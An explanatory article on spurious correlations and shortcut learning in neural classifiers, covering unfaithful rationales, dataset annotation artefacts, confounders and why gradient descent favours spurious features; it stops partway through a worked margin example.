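# Spurious correlations in neural models, and why accurate predictions can come with meaningless rationales

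## What a rationale is, and two ways it can be meaningless

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between some property of the data and the right answer that holds in one dataset but has no stable basis outside it. Neural networks learn by adjusting their parameters until their outputs match labelled examples, and they readily pick up such links. A network that sorts reviews into positive and negative may depend on punctuation or very common words and still get most reviews right. One way to check for this is to look at a *rationale*, which is the part of the input, or the written reason, offered to explain a prediction.

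*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) includes a beer review that describes the beer's murky, honey-coloured look, then mentions plantains, pineapple rind and pepper. The model has to judge whether the reviewer liked the beer's appearance. It correctly predicts a positive label, but its rationale is a single full stop. In this model, a selector picks a passage and a predictor sees only that passage, so the full stop was the predictor's basis for the answer. The paper calls the example cherry-picked, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

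A full stop can also be highlighted because the explanation misreports what the model relied on. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) found accurate text classifiers whose attention weights, a common source of highlighting, fell heavily on punctuation, although shuffling the weights barely changed the predictions. The highlighting explains such a model poorly, and the model may have been relying on the opinion words. A strange-looking rationale is not enough to establish what a model relied on or whether the explanation reports it correctly, which are separate questions.

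### An exclamation mark in 1,000 reviews

Developers normally test a classifier on examples set aside at random from the same collection as the training data. Such examples are *in-distribution*, while examples from a source where some of the patterns differ are *out-of-distribution*.

Suppose that in a set of 1,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, an exclamation mark appears in 450 of the positive reviews and 50 of the negative ones, so the mark agrees with the label 90% of the time. A rule that ignores every word and predicts "positive" only when it finds the mark will score about 90% on a new test set from the same source. A second rule, which classifies reviews by the opinion they express but gets one in ten wrong because of sarcasm or mixed verdicts, also scores 90%. On a different website, exclamation marks come mostly from angry customers, and the mark agrees with the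 label only 10% of the time. The punctuation rule's accuracy drops to 10% there, while the opinion rule's stays at 90% if sarcastic and mixed reviews are no more common.

No one could have told the two rules apart by their in-distribution scores. If the rules make mistakes independently, they disagree on about 180 of the 1,000 reviews, but each is right on half of those, so their total scores are the same. Scoring two groups of reviews separately would show the difference. The *majority group* is the 900 reviews where the mark agrees with the label, and the *minority group* is the other 100. The punctuation rule is right on every review in the majority group and wrong on every review in the minority group, while the opinion rule scores about 90% in both. But people rarely split a test set by exclamation marks unless they already suspect that the model relies on them.

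The opinion here is a *core feature*, a property that determines the label wherever the task is posed. The exclamation mark is a *spurious feature*, and it becomes a *shortcut* once a trained model relies on it. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal version. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks:

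P(label | core, spurious) ≠ P(label | core)

During deployment the two sides are equal. The film reviews fit the training half of this definition if "core" means the opinion that the imperfect rule assigns to a review. The rule's positive readings are right 90% of the time, rising to 405 cases out of 410, or almost 99%, when the review also has an exclamation mark. The reversed website goes further than the definition requires, because the exclamation mark there is associated with the opposite label.

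*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature irrelevant to the intended task, even if the correlation is perfect. The water behind a bird is spurious when the task is to classify the bird by its looks, but relevant when the task is to classify it by habitat. This seems the better definition for everyday use because it makes clear that somebody has to decide what the task is, which no statistic from a single dataset can do. The survey's examples of shortcuts include sentiment classifiers that depend on the distribution of *stop words*, very common words such as "the" and "of".

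Trained networks behave much like the punctuation rule. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape, position or the number of white pixels would each have been enough to classify pictures from the same distribution as the training set. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the category.

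*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) reports a larger experiment with results close to the numbers above. The network had to distinguish the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random so that shape alone could predict at most 75% of them. The experimenters then coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another, and 10% in the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data, while one trained on grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0%. A rule based on colour alone would have scored 10% on the test data, so the first network probably used shape as well, and reliance on a shortcut is often partial in this way.

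Models like these are often called "Clever Hans" models, after a horse exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but in 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to the questioner's involuntary movements. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name "Clever Hans" to an image classifier that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a widely used benchmark carried the tag, and the classifier's accuracy on the benchmark's test set was excellent.

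### Four kinds of explanation

Since accuracy can conceal a shortcut, researchers turn to explanations of single predictions. Four kinds matter here.

- Attention weights come from inside the network. An attention layer combines information from every position in the input, and gives each position a share between 0 and 1. Displaying the shares as shading over the words produces a highlighted text at no extra cost.
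- Selected passages come from models built like the one that read the beer review. The selector's choice is the explanation, and the predictor has no access to the rest of the text.
- Importance scores attach a number to each word or pixel, meant to measure its contribution to the prediction. Most methods compute them after training and leave the model as it is.
- Written reasons are sentences that a language model produces before or after its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) reviews evidence that such text can read like a sound derivation and yet omit factors that affected the answer.

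The simplest importance score deletes one word and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write it as

importance of word *i* = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word *i*)

where x is the input, y is the label the model originally predicted, and f is the probability the model gives to that label. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.96 for the review "Lovely film!" and 0.60 once the exclamation mark is gone. The mark's score is 0.36. A negative score would mean that the word had counted against the prediction.

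This *leave-one-out* method requires a separate run of the model for every word. A faster approximation uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as the numbers representing a word change. Multiplying each of those numbers by its gradient and adding up the products gives an estimated score for the word. A single forward and backward pass through the network provides the gradients for every word in the text.

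Even the exact version can fail on a very simple model. If a review ends in two exclamation marks, deleting either one leaves the other in place, so the punctuation rule's prediction doesn't change. Both marks therefore score zero, even though the prediction depends only on them.

### Faithful and plausible

The standard terms for this kind of failure come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many papers measure plausibility but draw conclusions about faithfulness.

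They hold that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with human rationales does not solve this problem. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of texts in which people have marked the supporting evidence, treats agreement with those marks as a measure of plausibility, which does not show whether the model relied on the same words.

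A rationale can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the model more when it highlighted content words, but every highlight would still be a false account of what the model did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats utility as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

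"How the model arrived at its prediction" is hard to measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a workable test: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. When the model applies the punctuation rule to "Lovely film!", an observer who is told that the exclamation mark decided the answer will correctly predict that removing it flips the answer. An observer who is told that "lovely" decided it will wrongly expect the answer to stay the same. The test also allows for degrees of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg want. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and they think researchers will probably never find a strictly faithful one.

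### The same full stop from different causes

Treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing for a moment gives four combinations.

| What the model relied on | The explanation | What the reader may see | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | Faithful | Words of opinion | Confidence in the model is justified |
| Core feature | Unfaithful | A full stop or "the" | A sound model looks broken |
| Spurious feature | Faithful | A full stop or "the" | The reader has a true warning |
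| Spurious feature | Unfaithful | Words of opinion | The shortcut stays hidden |

The table shows the most damaging errors, but an unfaithful explanation can go wrong in other ways. It could highlight the wrong opinion word or the wrong punctuation mark.

An absurd explanation can be very valuable when it is faithful. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a support vector machine, which is not a neural network, to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It reached 94% test accuracy. They explained its predictions with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of one input. The words LIME highlighted included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

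On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier scored 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. A version trained without many of the unhelpful words scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Someone choosing by test accuracy alone would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages. The nonsense words were good evidence about the model, and its drop in accuracy on the web pages supports this.

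Ribeiro and colleagues also tested such explanations on people. They deliberately trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, and three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The sample is small, and the test was about as favourable to explanations as one could build, because the planted shortcut is easy to see.

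The same kind of explanation can also lead an engineer to reject a sound model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some image models on data with a planted signal, such as a hospital tag on X-rays, and others on data without it. They tested each model's reliance on the signal by adding it to clean images and counting how often the prediction switched to the associated class. In the models they classed as normal, this happened less than 10% of the time, but importance maps could still indicate that those models depended on the signal.

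Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. If the model relied on something irrelevant or improper, a sensible-looking explanation removes the judge's reason to check.

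A reader who knows about reviews or horses can tell from the explanation alone whether the highlighted words are a good reason for the label, but not whether the model used them. A correct prediction doesn't settle this, since every row of the table is compatible with one. Finding out requires changing the input and watching the output. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse pictures, their classifier's confidence in "horse" fell sharply, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from car to horse. The importance map that highlighted the tag had therefore correctly shown that this model used it.

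That check was possible because the map highlighted something specific enough to cut out and paste elsewhere. People often fail to find such a feature. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 participants judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. None of the three explanation methods helped participants detect that the model relied on a planted signal if they hadn't been told about it beforehand. Only one method helped those who knew what to look for, and only when the signal was visible.

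## How label-predicting patterns get into a dataset

Adebayo and colleagues planted the signals in their experiments, but similar ones get into ordinary datasets by accident. These unintended signals can come from the habits of the people who write or label the examples, from a hidden cause that influences two properties of a text, or from the choice of sources.

### Habits of the people who write the examples

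The best-documented case is natural language inference, in which a model reads a *premise* and a *hypothesis* and chooses one of three labels. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if the premise does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to choose the label, because a hypothesis such as "A woman is asleep" could have any of the three, depending on the premise.

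Román Jaimes (2025) trained ELECTRA-Small, a small language model, on the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has about 550,000 sentence pairs, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*. The model chose the right label 89.4% of the time when it had both sentences. The same architecture scored 61.6% when trained on only the hypothesis, the second sentence in each pair, while guessing would give 33.3%.

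Researchers have known since 2018 that a classifier can often predict the label without the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier based only on single words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypothesis. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, and about 53% of those in MultiNLI, a later dataset that covers more genres. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural classifier on ten datasets, also without the premises. It reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI and beat the rule "always choose the most common label" on six of the ten. On one of those six, it also beat the best published result for models given both sentences. On the other four datasets, it did no better than the rule.

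The label-predicting patterns in SNLI come from how the dataset was made. Its creators showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for one new sentence per label. Gururangan and colleagues think the workers came up with shortcuts to write quickly. A worker can contradict almost any caption by negating it or by saying that somebody is sleeping. They can easily write an entailed sentence by replacing "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors", and a neutral one by adding a purpose that the photo doesn't show. The instructions may have encouraged this, because their sample caption was about two dogs running through a field and the sample answers included "There are animals outdoors" and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

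These habits produced patterns that strongly predict the label. Román Jaimes counted 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in SNLI's hypotheses, all of them in contradictions. "Is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, 86% of them in contradictions. Length is also informative, since about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral.

Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns *annotation artefacts*. They point out that an artefact can exist even if every example is correct, because the fault is in the mix of examples. This makes artefacts hard to remove. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word only in entailed and neutral hypotheses, so it would predict those labels instead.

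Collecting more data in the same way does not help either, as Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show with a simple model. Imagine a pool of reviews in which "amazing" occurs equally often with both labels. Someone builds a dataset from this pool, but whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative review, they throw the review back with probability *r*. For each positive review with the word that enters the dataset, only 1 − *r* negative ones do, so

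P(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

The result is 50% when *r* is 0, about 67% when *r* is 0.5, and about 91% when *r* is 0.9. The number of reviews does not appear in the formula, so a bigger dataset doesn't reduce the bias, though it makes the bias easier to detect. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, but not if they all picked up the same habit from their instructions.

Gardner and colleagues also tested every word in SNLI for a link with a label, using a strict threshold because they were testing 28,000 words. By their formula, a word that occurs 100 times counts as an artefact only if it appears with one label at least about 57% of the time. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, the threshold is about 36%, barely above the one-third expected by chance. The two words with the strongest statistical evidence for "neutral" were the very common words "for" and "to".

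### Hidden common causes

Some correlations would remain even if every writer were careful. *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (2012) describes how users of the website BeerAdvocate rate a beer's look, smell, taste and feel separately but write one review covering all of them. A beer that scores well on one aspect tends to score well on the others. *Comparing Without Saying* (2026) reports chi-square tests of whether pairs of these ratings are independent, and the tests decisively reject independence. The largest value, 628, is for taste and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). Chi-square values grow with the number of reviews, so they are better evidence that a link exists than of its strength. Reviewers also use some of the same words for different aspects, such as "malt" and "hop" for both smell and taste.

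A beer's taste and smell may be correlated because both depend on the brand. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which half of all beers come from a good brand. A good brand gives a beer a 90% chance of tasting good and, separately, a 90% chance of smelling good. For other brands, both chances are 10%. The smell label matches the smell described in the review 90% of the time.

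Suppose a review praises the taste. The beer then has a 90% chance of coming from a good brand, so the chance that it smells good is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and the chance of a positive smell label is

0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756

A model could therefore use the words about taste to predict the smell label correctly about three times in four, although taste has no effect on smell in this example. Statisticians call the brand a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things correlate even when neither affects the other.

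In this example, once the smell is known, the chance of a positive label is 90% whether or not the beer tastes good. A model that interpreted every remark about smell correctly would gain nothing from the remarks about taste, but a model that sometimes misinterprets the remarks about smell can improve its score by using both. Beer reviews are therefore a natural test for models that select a passage as their explanation, and Liu and colleagues show one such model selecting words about taste to explain a smell label.

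Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, created a stronger version of this link to see whether a model would use it. They joined each passage about a beer's palate to a passage about aroma with the same rating, then trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict the palate rating. It scored 91.2% on new texts built the same way, but only 69.5% on texts where the two ratings always differed. A model that used only the aroma passage would have scored zero on those texts, so BERT clearly used the palate passage too. The two ratings don't match perfectly in real reviews, so the effect would probably be smaller there.

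### The choice of sources

When two data sources differ in both their labels and some irrelevant property, that property predicts the label in the combined dataset. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, professional film critics tend to write more formally and give lower ratings than casual viewers, so formal language is correlated with low ratings in a dataset that includes both. The source tag on the horse pictures in the previous section is a visual example.

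Zhou and colleagues knew of no dataset designed to test this, so they had a language model rewrite Yelp reviews in a formal or casual style depending on the star rating. BERT predicted the rating correctly 60.8% of the time when style and rating were linked as in training, and 41.5% when the researchers reversed the link.

Taking text from a single source can also create these patterns. SNLI's captions came from Flickr, where people post many pictures of dogs. This is probably why "cat" came to predict contradiction, since a worker who wants to contradict a caption about a dog can write about a cat. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation is correlated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions.

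Using a wider range of sources seems to help somewhat. MultiNLI took its premises from sources including fiction, letters and telephone conversations. Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier beat always guessing the most common label by about 20 points on MultiNLI, compared with 35 on SNLI. The margin on MultiNLI is still large, perhaps because people wrote the hypotheses on request in both datasets.

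### What stop words alone can predict

Most of these patterns involve content words, such as "sleeping" or "cat". In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) asked how much a classifier could learn from stop words. They used six datasets with two equally common labels: film reviews from IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), business reviews from Yelp, tweets sorted by emotion, and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages.

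Their simplest method needs no neural network. For each stop word *w*, they calculated P(*w*), its share of all the stop words in the positive training examples, and Q(*w*), its share in the negative ones. The score of a text is the log of a likelihood ratio, which is a sum over its stop words:

score = Σ log( P(w) / Q(w) )

Small differences in word frequency can add up. Suppose "and" accounts for 6% of the stop words in positive reviews and 5% in negative ones. A single "and" multiplies the odds that a review is positive by only 1.2, but ten multiply them by 1.2 to the power of 10, or about six, if each occurrence counts as independent evidence.

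For the second method, the shuffled-stop-words test, Liusie and colleagues kept only the stop words from each text and shuffled them. They trained BERT on these lists and tested it on new ones. The table compares its accuracy with that of the likelihood-ratio score and of BERT trained and tested on ordinary text. Guessing would give 50% in every row.

| Dataset | Full text, BERT | Likelihood-ratio score | Shuffled stop words, BERT |
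|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 97.6% | 70.4% | 77.3% |
| IMDB | 94.2% | 64.3% | 68.7% |
| BoolQ | 66.9% | 57.5% | 63.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 85.2% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| SST | 92.4% | 62.4% | 60.3% |
| Twitter | 98.4% | 58.2% | 57.8% |

On BoolQ, BERT scored less than four points higher with the whole question and passage than with a jumble of stop words, which suggests that it had learned little about answering the questions.

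Liusie and colleagues go a little too far in treating any accuracy above chance on this test as the product of spurious features. Their stop words come from the NLTK software library's standard list, which includes "no", "not" and "very". A review with many uses of "not" may well be a complaint, so some of the 77.3% on Yelp could come from words that do carry opinion. But the result doesn't seem to depend only on negation. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) looked at the words that simple classifiers relied on most when trained on IMDB reviews. "My", "has", "both" and "its" counted towards a positive verdict, and "your" and "own" towards a negative one.

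### A pattern that is available may go unused

A model trained only on stop words has to use them, but a model trained on full reviews can also use words like "brilliant" and "boring", and may ignore the stop words. The 77.3% and 68.7% figures therefore describe the datasets and don't show what an ordinary model trained on those datasets relies on.

Liusie and colleagues separately tested whether models rely on stop words by training them on complete IMDB reviews and then showing them only shuffled stop words. Pretrained BERT scored 57.7%, and a network of the same design without pretraining scored 60.0%. Both did better than chance but worse than the BERT model trained on stop words, which scored 68.7%. When they repeated the experiment with Yelp reviews, the gap was wider, with BERT scoring 56.6% and the network without pretraining scoring 65.0%.

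These scores are hard to interpret because a jumble of stop words looks nothing like the reviews the models learned from. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that when a model trained on full inputs gives the same answer with part of the input missing, it may have depended on the part that remains, or it may be reacting oddly to unfamiliar input.

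Liusie and colleagues also ran a test on complete texts, which avoids this difficulty. They applied the models trained on IMDB reviews to tweets, then ranked the tweets by the stop-word score calculated from IMDB. A model that had learned IMDB's stop-word pattern should call high-scoring tweets positive more often than their true labels justify. The network without pretraining showed this bias strongly, while BERT showed it only mildly. BERT also transferred better to tweets, scoring 71.2% against 59.1%. The stop-word bias may explain part of that difference, but pretraining changes much else about a model, and the experiment doesn't separate the causes.

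Román Jaimes argues that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, probably relies on spurious correlations. That is a good reason not to be impressed by a score of 60%, but we can't tell from it how the model that scored 89.4% got its answers. That model could have used the premise even for examples that could be labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone.

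Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the leading models of 2018 relied heavily on artefacts. They split SNLI's test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. Three models that read both sentences scored 92–93% on the easy examples and 69–73% on the hard ones. The drop fits their conclusion, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons.

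A more direct test is to change the premise and see whether the prediction changes too. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained one version of the language model RoBERTa on SNLI hypotheses alone, which scored 70%, and another on full pairs, which scored 91%. They then picked 300 SNLI examples that a weak model could solve and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypothesis as it was. In one example, the original premise described a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis said she was riding it in a desert. In the new premise she rides the ox across the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment.

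A model that ignored the premise would have given the same answer as before and got every edited example wrong. The full version of RoBERTa predicted the new correct label in about 73% of cases. Its accuracy was lowest, at 42%, when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the premise, but does not prove that it is.

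Elazar and colleagues automated a similar check by replacing the premise with one from a random example, which should nearly always make "neutral" the right answer. They counted how often models changed a previous answer of entailment or contradiction. On MultiNLI, the rate ranged from 46.9% to 81.8% across 12 models, so these models often kept an answer that the new premise no longer supported. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, the models changed their answers at least 97% of the time, although part of the input was highly predictive there too. The check can miss other shortcuts. A model that only counts the words two sentences share would pass, because random pairs share few words.

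Higher accuracy did not always come with greater reliance on the premise. Elazar and colleagues tested GPT-3 on MultiNLI without further training, and it changed its answer in 92.9% of cases when its prompt contained no worked examples. Adding three examples per label raised its accuracy on the ordinary test but lowered this rate to 62.0%. The researchers suspect the model may have memorised parts of the dataset.

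### Should any single word predict the label?

So far "spurious" has covered both "cat" and "not", and researchers disagree about whether it should. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view. They hold that in a real test of language understanding no single word should carry any information about the label. With two labels, this means

P(label | word) = 0.5 for every word

Gardner and colleagues use the term *competency problems* for tasks in which no single word should be informative about the label on its own. Even "amazing" should be uninformative by itself in a review, because a competent reader knows that it can appear in a sarcastic remark or after a negation. They accept that the word helps if the goal is only to sort reviews accurately. But they want to measure whether a machine understands how sentences express opinions, and a word that predicts the label lets it answer correctly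 without that understanding.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this condition treats two properties as one. A word is *informative* if seeing it changes the odds of a label. The label is *invariant* to the word if replacing the word would not change the correct label. Researchers can measure informativeness from counts in the data, but invariance depends on what causes the label.

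Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. The word "pizza" then helps predict a positive label, but changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the sushi was amazing" doesn't make the review less positive. Eisenstein regards this kind of correlation, where a word predicts the label but changing the word doesn't change the label, as the classic spurious correlation and the one worth removing. It's likely to fail on other data, because reviewers with different tastes could reverse it.

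The word "not" can be spurious even though it affects what a sentence means. In a hypothetical set of reviews, half positive and half negative, every review is one of four sentences. Positive reviews say "It was great" 90% of the time and "It was not disappointing" otherwise. Negative reviews say "It was disappointing" 70% of the time and "It was not great" otherwise. "Not" appears in 10% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones, so three-quarters of the reviews that contain it are negative. Similarly, three-quarters of the reviews that contain "great" are positive. Both words are therefore spurious under the competency condition. Yet deleting "not" reverses the meaning of either sentence it appears in, so a reader who ignored it would misread those reviews.

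Gardner and colleagues' criterion requires all four sentences to be equally common. Eisenstein thinks real language will almost never be so evenly balanced, and the number of such conditions grows with the variety of sentences. Balancing the sentences also would not change how much the label depends on "not". He thinks counting words can help find suspicious correlations, but deciding which ones are a threat requires knowledge of the task.

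"Horror" is an easier case. The simple classifiers that Kaushik and colleagues trained on IMDB reviews associated "horror" with negative verdicts and "romantic" with positive ones. "Horror" fails the competency condition because the word alone is informative about the label. It also counts as spurious for Eisenstein, since "a dull horror film" is as negative as "a dull romantic film". This would be true even if horror films were worse on average, because the task is to report what this reviewer thought of this film. Kaushik and colleagues asked people to reverse the verdict of reviews with as few changes as possible, and the editors kept the genre words. Adding the edited reviews to the training data removed the correlation between genre and verdict.

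Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn the distinction into two probabilities. A word's *probability of necessity* is the chance that an example's label would change if another suitable word replaced it. Its *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding it to an example with a different label would produce the first example's label. "Horror" normally scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model should use it, but only together with the words around it. Context can change these values. For example, "horror" does express an opinion when a reviewer writes that the acting was "a horror".

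The two kinds of dependence can occur together. In SNLI, "not" often does make a hypothesis contradict its premise, but the workers' frequent use of negation to write contradictions strengthens the link. A good model should use the legitimate part of this dependence and ignore the excess. A rationale that highlights "not" may therefore show evidence the model was right to use, whereas one that highlights "horror" as a genre label, if faithful, suggests that the model relies on a spurious pattern.

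Excess reliance on a necessary feature is hard to measure. An experimenter can replace "horror" with "romantic" and expect the same prediction, but replacing "not" should change the prediction, so the experimenter has to vary the context instead, which introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues demonstrate the problem with word overlap, another feature that is necessary but not sufficient for entailment. They tested RoBERTa on pairs in which the premise shares most of its words with the hypothesis but doesn't entail it. RoBERTa got 93.6% right on pairs from MultiNLI and 56.2% on pairs from a purpose-built test set with grammatical constructions that are rare in MultiNLI.

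## Why training by gradient descent prefers the spurious feature

When a dataset contains both a core and a spurious feature, how much a network relies on each depends partly on how it is trained. Nearly all neural networks learn by *gradient descent*. At each step, the training program measures the error of the current predictions, calculates which small changes to the parameters would reduce it fastest, and makes those changes. In *stochastic* gradient descent (SGD), each step uses only a small random batch of examples.

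For classification, the error is usually the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is close to zero when the model is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong. It doesn't depend on whether a feature is core or spurious.

### When the spurious feature adds information

In the earlier example of 1,000 film reviews, the opinion rule and the exclamation mark each match the label 90% of the time. A model that uses only the opinion can be 90% sure of each answer, for an average loss of 0.325. If the errors of the two features are independent, a model that uses both can be almost 99% sure when they agree and must guess when they conflict, for an average loss of 0.179.

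Both models are right on 90% of reviews, but training favours the one that also uses the exclamation mark because its loss is lower. On the website where the link is reversed, that model's accuracy falls to 50%. Similarly, for the coloured digits described earlier, colour predicted the partly random training labels better than shape did. In such cases gradient descent is working as intended, since the best predictor for the training distribution uses the spurious feature.

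### When the core feature predicts every label

Shortcuts also appear when the spurious feature adds nothing. The shape of a bird determines whether it is a waterbird, so a network could reduce its loss to zero without using the background, yet trained networks often do use it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, call these *perception tasks* and reproduce the problem with a model simple enough to analyse. Each input is a list of numbers:

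x = (10z, y, noise)

The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature is the second number in the input, and it always equals y. The spurious feature z equals y 90% of the time, and the input contains it multiplied by 10. The other numbers are random and unrelated to the label. The model is linear, so it multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a score f(x), and predicts the sign of the score.

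Puli and colleagues trained this model on 1,000 samples with 300 dimensions, of which 298 were noise. A model that used only the second number in each sample would have been right every time. The trained model classified every training sample correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where z equalled y only 10% of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. On new samples, it was right about 90% of the time in the majority group, where z agrees with the label, and about 30% of the time in the minority group.

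The factor of 10 gives the spurious feature a head start. If all weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of its input times the label. That average is 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 for the spurious feature and 1 for the core feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for a different model, in which the spurious part of the network initially learns faster if

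spurious strength × (2α − 1) > core strength

where α is the share of training examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At 90% agreement, the spurious feature has to be at least 1.25 times as strong. But a head start doesn't explain why the model still relies on the spurious feature after 50,000 passes.

### Margins and the cheapest solution

Puli and colleagues' explanation depends on the *margin*, which is the label times the score, y × f(x). A positive margin means a correct prediction, and a larger one means a more confident prediction. The log loss of an example is

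log(1 + e^(−margin))

The loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights even after the model classifies every training sample correctly. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so only the relative sizes of the weights affect the predictions.

As the weights grow, the samples with the smallest margins account for nearly all of the remaining loss. The relative sizes of the weights gradually approach those that maximize the smallest margin for a given sum of squared weights. The *minimum-norm solution* has the same proportions. It is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares (the squared norm) that gives every training sample a margin of at least 1.

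Using the core feature alone requires a weight of 1, for a squared norm of 1. A weight of only 0.1 on the spurious feature, the number 10z, gives every majority sample a margin of 1, for a squared norm of 0.01. This weight also gives every minority sample a margin of −1, but the model can correct those samples through the noise.

The following example illustrates the construction in Puli and colleagues' proof, using figures that are not from their paper. There are 900 majority samples, 100 minority samples and 30,000 noise dimensions. The model puts a weight of 0.16 on the spurious feature and zero on the core feature. Its noise weights are 0.000105 times the sum of the 100 minority samples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its sample's label.

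A minority sample's own noise is part of that sum, and the noise's overlap with itself, about 30,000, adds about 3.15 to the sample's margin. Any other sample overlaps with the sum only by chance, typically by about √(100 × 30,000) ≈ 1,732, which changes its margin by only about 0.18 in either direction.

| Sample | Spurious feature's contribution | Noise contribution | Typical margin |
|---|---|---|---|
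| Majority, training | +1.6 | 0 ± 0.18 | 1.6 |
| Minority, training | −1.6 | 3.15 ± 0.18 | 1.55 |
| Majority, new | +1.6 | 0 ± 0.18 | 1.6 |
| Minority, new | −1.6 | 0 ± 0.18 | −1.6 |

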